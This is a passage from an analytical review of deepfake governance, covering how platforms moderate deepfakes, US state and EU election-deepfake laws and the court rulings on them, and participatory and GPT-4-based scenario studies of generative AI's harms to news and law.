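Publicity moderation concerns how much exposure deepfakes receive. Diakopoulos and Johnson leave it out of their ACM column, probably because they wrote the column for technical experts, and decisions about exposure belong mostly to platforms and news editors. A platform can remove a deepfake, label it or reduce its reach.

In the Carnegie collection by Stanton and colleagues, Megan Metzger of Stanford reviews the evidence for each. Removing a fake works on the platform that does so, but people may still see it elsewhere, including in news coverage, as happened with the Pelosi clip. Journalists have to consider whether debunking an obscure fake would give it a bigger audience. Facebook claimed that ranking a post lower in users' feeds cut its spread by about 80 percent. Messaging services like WhatsApp have no such feed, so WhatsApp limited forwarding. One study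 found that this could slow the spread of content about tenfold but didn't stop the most viral messages from reaching everyone in the network.

Danks and Parker, in their memo on the ethics of these measures, argue that platforms may remove a fabrication if it presents false information about someone without their consent and is likely to do them significant harm. They would lower this threshold where a platform can restore posts quickly, because the platform can undo a mistaken removal but not the harm a fake does while it is up. They are more skeptical of downranking. They argue that a platform should remove a fake or restrict sharing if it is harmful enough, and should usually leave its ranking alone otherwise.

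This seems too strict, because a platform often doesn't know at first whether a video is fake. Lowering the video's rank for a few hours while fact-checkers investigate is even easier to reverse than removing it, so Danks and Parker's own argument about mistakes supports lowering the rank.

Labels interfere least with speech, and how well they work depends heavily on their design. In experiments that Google's Jigsaw unit shared with Metzger, about 70 percent of people recognized a synthetic video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page first, compared with about 50 percent when notices appeared inside the video.

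Tenhundfeld and colleagues tested whether people remember labels. They showed 204 participants about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, some real and some synthetic, each correctly labeled underneath. Participants later saw a list of statements from the clips and correctly identified 93.8 percent of those from deepfakes and 84.2 percent of those from real clips. People who disliked Biden did better, perhaps because they paid closer attention to a speaker they distrusted.

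These are good results, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The participants were 22 years old on average, and every clip had an accurate label. On a real platform many fakes will have no label, and Goodman and colleagues warn of an "implied truth effect", in which people take unlabeled content to be accurate. Remembering a label may not be enough either, since in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment a fake confession still influenced people who believed a warning that it was fake. Labels also do little for people depicted in deepfakes who object to any use of their likeness.

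Platforms adopted their first rules on deepfakes shortly before the 2020 election. Meneses reports that in January of that year, Facebook promised to remove edited media if an average person wouldn't notice the editing and would probably believe that someone had said words they never said. That rule would have allowed the Pelosi clip, because the words were hers. In February, Twitter announced a broader policy of removing or warning about synthetic or manipulated media likely to cause harm. It later reported labeling 300,000 tweets, or 0.2 percent of election-related posts, as misleading in the weeks around the election, but did not mention deepfakes.

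By May 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, required users to label realistic video and audio that they had created or altered digitally. Goodman and colleagues point out that the rule covers plenty of harmless editing, so strict compliance would make labels too common to mean anything. The rule also relies on the person posting to be honest. A satirist may comply, but the makers of the fake Warren video would have a strong reason not to.

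### Deepfake laws and free speech

American platforms have a lot of freedom to set their own rules. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, people generally can't sue a platform for what its users post or for taking posts down. State legislators have therefore mostly aimed their laws at the people who make and distribute deepfakes.

California, one of the first states to act, passed AB 730 in 2019. The law prohibited distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election in order to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. News outlets could still show a fake if they clearly disclosed that it was inaccurate or of questionable authenticity. A law like this would apply to the Warren video but not to the Sharpton message or the false testimonials about Buttigieg, because no candidate appears in them.

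The main obstacle to such laws is the First Amendment, which protects many false statements. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve. Some states had already tried to criminalize election lies of every kind, but courts struck down most of those laws, as Thomas Kadri notes in the Carnegie collection.

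California passed two stronger laws in 2024 and lost in court on both. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who made a parody campaign ad in which a synthetic Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". One law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive content about elections. Judge John Mendez ruled that it violated Section 230 (The Washington Times, 2025). The other, AB 2839, let anyone who received a materially deceptive election deepfake sue the person who distributed it.

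Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he thought the state could have relied on fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation. He also objected that the law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so it would not have covered the veterans' video.

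The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but Mendez still struck it down. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the disclaimer would have been too large to fit on his videos, and Mendez held that requiring one would "kill the joke". California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026.

Shanlyn Park, a federal judge in Hawaii, reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 about the state's Act 191, which also exempted deepfakes with prominent disclaimers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the order at length. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people identify deepfakes, but said improving it would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state can't sacrifice free speech for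 efficiency.

In both cases, the judges treated Diakopoulos and Johnson's first response, literacy, as a reason for blocking legislation. Literacy is less restrictive than a ban, but the experiments on it are too mixed to show that it would work as well in the last days of a campaign. The rulings don't depend on such evidence, however, because under strict scrutiny the state must prove that the alternatives are inadequate.

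Mendez did suggest narrower laws that might survive. A state could prohibit demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. Such laws would probably cover the Sharpton message and the blackmail texts, but not most fakes about candidates. This distinction is sensible because candidates can answer lies about themselves and sue for defamation, while a voter who goes to the wrong polling place may discover the lie too late to vote.

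Other state laws have had mixed results. Minnesota bans people from knowingly distributing certain deepfakes within 90 days of an election without the subject's consent. In February 2026, an appeals court left that ban in place while a lawsuit continues. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the state legislator who challenged the ban waited 16 months before asking the court to block it, so the decision doesn't show that the ban is constitutional.

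A Montana political committee altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that in September 2026 a judge blocked the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the committee and its treasurer, but left the law enforceable against everyone else.

American disclosure rules therefore vary by state. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes even with a warning. Shortly before the midterms, Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that neither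 state had a disclosure requirement. Goldin (2026) found in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that even in states with laws, some campaigns ran AI-made ads without disclosing the use of AI.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, says that anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, whether or not it concerns an election. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. Obvious satire still needs a disclosure, but its makers may give it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which partly answers Mendez's objection about killing the joke.

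## From the authors' scenarios to scenario writing for generative AI

In 2023, while the European disclosure rule was still a draft, Diakopoulos and two new collaborators asked people across the European Union to write stories about AI and then say whether such a rule would change the stories. The collaborators were Kimon Kieslich, a social scientist, and Natali Helberger, a law professor, both at the University of Amsterdam. Johnson was not an author. The study covered the effect of generative AI on the news, a broader subject than election deepfakes. Generative AI is software that learns from existing material to create new text, images, audio or video.

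Kieslich and colleagues cite the deepfake article as a successful use of scenario writing, and credit it for their instruction that stories should be creative, specific, believable and plausible. Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had argued elsewhere that people contribute intentions to an outcome while machines contribute only causes, and called the combination triadic agency. Kieslich and colleagues also use this idea, to examine whether the characters in a story meant harm, were careless or had good intentions.

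The two projects have other similarities that suggest a wider continuity, though many scenario methods share them. In both, a scenario has a setting, characters and a plot. Researchers in the later project also asked participants what could prevent the events, as Diakopoulos and Johnson had in their 2019 feedback form.

### From two writers to more than a hundred

The biggest change was who wrote the scenarios. Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that experts' expectations about technology are prone to bias, and argue that the harms people find depend on who is looking. Their solution is participatory foresight, in which a diverse range of people, including laypeople, imagine a technology's consequences. Laypeople may notice side effects in everyday life that specialists miss. Two academics wrote the election scenarios, and a poll worker or campaign volunteer might have thought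 of different ones.

In August and September 2023, the researchers recruited 156 EU residents through Prolific, an online survey platform. A third were news consumers, a third technology developers, and a third content creators such as journalists and copywriters. After reading about what generative AI could and couldn't do, each participant wrote a story of about 300 words on how it might harm the news environment five years later. The main character had to come from the writer's own group, because people in an earlier test had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. The researchers paid a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

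The researchers discarded 20 stories that were off topic and another 17 that showed at least two signs of AI authorship, such as a high score from an AI detector or a writing time of less than 20 minutes. That left 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers.

They then used thematic analysis, labeling the ideas in each story and grouping the labels into themes. Two researchers independently labeled 30 stories and agreed on a joint scheme before one of them labeled the rest. They identified 10 themes containing 50 specific impacts.

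### What the participants imagined

Worse journalism and lost jobs were the most common fears. Nearly every story included some decline in media quality. Fake news was also a central topic in all three groups, and writers often blamed right-wing or populist parties for its political use. In one news consumer's story, a man looks out of his window and wonders "what world was this where people can manipulate videos to this extent?"

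News consumers wrote more about mental health and about whether they could trust the news. Content creators worried about the quality of journalism and, when they suggested remedies, about copyright. The few stories about hacking came mostly from technology developers. Kieslich and colleagues take these differences as evidence that consulting different groups is valuable, and they probably are. But the researchers had told participants to write about a character from their own group, so some of the differences result from the instructions.

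The remedies fell into four categories: technical fixes, legal action, collective action and better journalism. In one story, victims of an app called PhotoMorph pressure its makers, who propose requiring photo identification so that users can alter only their own pictures. Diakopoulos and Johnson had similarly wanted developers to make tools harder to misuse. Many participants also imagined protests and social movements, which do not clearly fit any of the four responses in the deepfake article.

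Participants then considered a rule requiring clear disclosure of AI-generated content. Among those who answered, 44 percent of technology developers, 39 percent of news consumers and 34 percent of content creators thought it would be highly effective in their scenario. Twenty-nine percent of content creators expected it to have no effect, compared with 18 percent of developers and 15 percent of consumers. Some participants thought people would get used to labels, as they do to warnings on cigarette packs. Others pointed out that malicious actors would ignore the rule.

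Diakopoulos and Johnson followed each story with an ethical reflection. Kieslich and colleagues omit this step and mostly report what participants feared, without arguing about which fears are justified. Brey's complaint about scenarios that describe controversies without resolving them therefore applies more strongly to the survey than to the deepfake article. Kieslich and colleagues present their work as preparation for ethical analysis, including later work on who is responsible for what.

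### Stories written by a language model

The 50 impacts became the starting point for an experiment in which people no longer wrote the stories. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, wanted a cheap way to explore whether a policy might reduce a harm. Their method had four steps:

1. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write a story about one of the impacts, set in the United States in 2029.
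2. They gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the disclosure rule, and told it to rewrite the story as if the rule were in force.
3. They produced three such pairs for each impact, and two of the authors checked that the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 impacts that GPT-4 could not depict adequately, which left 117 pairs.
4. They recruited 234 people in the United States to rate both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected, and how specific the harm was to vulnerable groups. Six people rated each pair, and half of them saw the rewritten version first.

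Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.27 when the story included the rule. Raters also thought the harms would affect somewhat fewer people, while plausibility hardly changed. The table shows the average severity for each theme.

| Theme | Without the rule | With the rule | Statistically significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.78 | 3.06 | Yes |
| Labor | 3.83 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3.78 | 2.89 | Yes |
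| Media quality | 3.59 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Political | 4.08 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | 3.09 | Yes |
| Well-being | 3.94 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Education | 3.42 | 3.37 | No |
| Security | 3.67 | 3.56 | No |
| Social cohesion | 3.33 | 3.28 | No |

Political harms were rated the most severe at first, and the rule seemed to help. But GPT-4 had written each story's outcome. In one story, a news generator invents a scandal that drives a candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag, and all the readers pay attention to human fact-checkers. This outcome is much better than Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with warnings would suggest. Raters who gave the second version a lower severity score were reacting to its plot, so we can't tell from their scores whether a real label would have the same effect.

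GPT-4 also seems to have gotten the rule wrong at least once. In a story about an AI journalist called ODYSSEY, readers trust articles labeled as AI-generated because they believe humans have reviewed them. But Article 50 exempts text from disclosure if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the label doesn't show that a human reviewed the article.

Barnett and colleagues are careful to describe the effects as perceived. They recommend the method for brainstorming before more expensive experiments or pilot programs, and want policy experts to check whether the effects in the stories are realistic. That use is sensible, but the table is not a forecast of what Article 50 will achieve.

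The model's stories also covered a narrow range of harms. When the researchers asked for ten stories about well-being without naming a specific impact, nine were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. Even with specific prompts, GPT-4 produced no adequate set of stories about discrimination, perhaps because of safeguards against toxic output. It also failed to produce an adequate set about damage to reputation, one of the main harms in Diakopoulos and Johnson's classification. The researchers could spot these gaps because they had a list of harms that came from human writers.

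### Asking the public who should act

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) used stories written by GPT-4 to ask the public who should act and what they should do, a question taken from the deepfake article. They preferred machine-written stories for this study because human writers tend to mix several harms together.

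Forty people in the United States read stories about harms from a set of ten, including political manipulation and fake news, and suggested who could prevent each harm and how. The researchers merged similar answers and removed those that no policy could carry out, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. This left 228 suggestions, involving 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with the suggestions and how much priority each should have.

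Governments were responsible for 27 percent of the suggested actions, more than any other stakeholder, but for only 10 percent of the actions ranked in the top five for each harm. News publishers were responsible for 36 percent of these top-ranked actions and technology companies for 22 percent. Fact-checking was the most popular action, while bans and strict limits on AI consistently ranked near the bottom. Barnett and colleagues think this partly reflects the American preference for self-regulation, and suggest repeating the study in Europe.

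Participants mostly wanted technology companies and news publishers to prevent the creation of fake news, social media companies to stop its spread, and governments to punish offenders. This is more specific than Diakopoulos and Johnson's principle that everyone involved is responsible, but popular suggestions aren't necessarily good ones. Punishing people for false information would conflict with the First Amendment in many cases, and the researchers warn that it could lead to mass censorship. They included such ideas to report lay opinion without endorsing it.

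In the next study, a model did the rating as well. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for good combinations of the public's suggestions. There were 31 for political manipulation alone, which allows 2³¹, or just over two billion, combinations. To search them, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. They scored each combination with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

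F = αM − βC + γD

Here M is the reduction in perceived harm, C is the cost and D is the strength of public support. The weights α, β and γ let policymakers decide how much each matters. With equal weights, the search selected a few cheap and popular actions. When the researchers prioritized reducing harm, it selected many more actions.

To calculate M, the researchers had a language model rewrite the stories as if the policies were in force, then scored the results with a model adjusted to match lay people's ratings. They estimated the costs themselves. They acknowledge that their data reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", and expect policymakers to test promising options by other means. Such tests are essential because a high M means only that a model predicts people would find the rewritten stories less alarming.

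### Human writers again, on legal disputes

In *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) returned to human writers to draw on people's own experience of the law. They collected 100 stories about how generative AI might affect legal disputes five years in the future. Half of the writers lived in the EU and half in the United States, with 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in each group. It had become harder to ensure that people wrote the stories themselves, and 19 people withdrew theirs after the researchers questioned them about text that a detector had flagged as AI-generated.

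In the stories, AI advises clients, drafts letters, searches case law and sometimes acts as the judge. Legal professionals in the EU mentioned the most risks and those in the United States the fewest. EU citizens mentioned far fewer benefits than the other groups. Because there were only 25 stories per group, Kieslich and colleagues treat these differences as trends that need further study.

One European legal professional imagined an AI that reconstructs a traffic accident on video from recordings, photographs and testimony, creating an additional witness statement. A court would have to decide whether to treat the video as evidence or as fiction, even if nobody intended to deceive. In Diakopoulos and Johnson's election scenarios, the problem of verification arises mainly because people make fakes to mislead.

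The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI by judges as high-risk, but not similar uses by lawyers and citizens. The stories contain serious mistakes in both kinds of use. In one, a paralegal trusts an AI summary that leaves out important facts, and her client is denied asylum. Kieslich and colleagues use such cases to question the Act's distinction. A fictional case can show that a mistake would be serious, but not how often it would happen.

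### Selective stories and vivid ones

The instructions affected the mood of the stories. In the 2023 survey, the researchers asked specifically for risks or negative impacts. In the legal study, they asked more neutrally how AI could affect disputes, and many writers described savings, faster work and better access to justice. The earlier stories are therefore weak evidence that people are pessimistic about AI in the news.

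The choice of participants matters too. In the 2023 survey, 106 of the 119 writers were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. None of the writers mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts often raise. Kieslich and colleagues attribute this to low public awareness and to their study's focus on the media. They conclude that participatory methods should complement expert assessments and recommend recruiting more people from marginalized groups, for example through workshops with organizations that represent them.

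These problems are common to scenario methods. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Non-experts helped write or evaluate the scenarios in 64 percent of the papers, but they had control over the process in only five papers. Most often, researchers just consulted them, usually about scenarios that experts had written. The review quotes the scenario scholar Cynthia Selin, who calls scenarios "always selective and political". It examined why researchers use scenarios and who takes part, but did not test whether the scenarios anticipated real harms.

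Readers may also mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Each added event makes a story less probable, because all the events have to happen, but it can also make the story easier to picture. The Warren scenario requires a campaign willing to make the fake, a convincing video, rapid spread, a failed correction and a surge in turnout. If each of these had a 70 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 17 percent chance. The bonus in the 2023 survey may have added to the problem, since it rewarded stories for being creative and specific as well as plausible.

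Kieslich and colleagues reply that scenarios are not predictions, and suggest having experts or members of the public rate the likelihood of the events separately. The 2024 experiment did not include such a rating. Its participants gave the original stories an average of 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility, but some may have been rating likelihood instead, as with the 2019 feedback form. This uncertainty matters little when a story draws attention to a neglected possibility, such as the AI-made witness statement, but when researchers average ratings of stories to compare policies, a harm that people can easily picture may receive more attention than a more likely one that is harder to picture.
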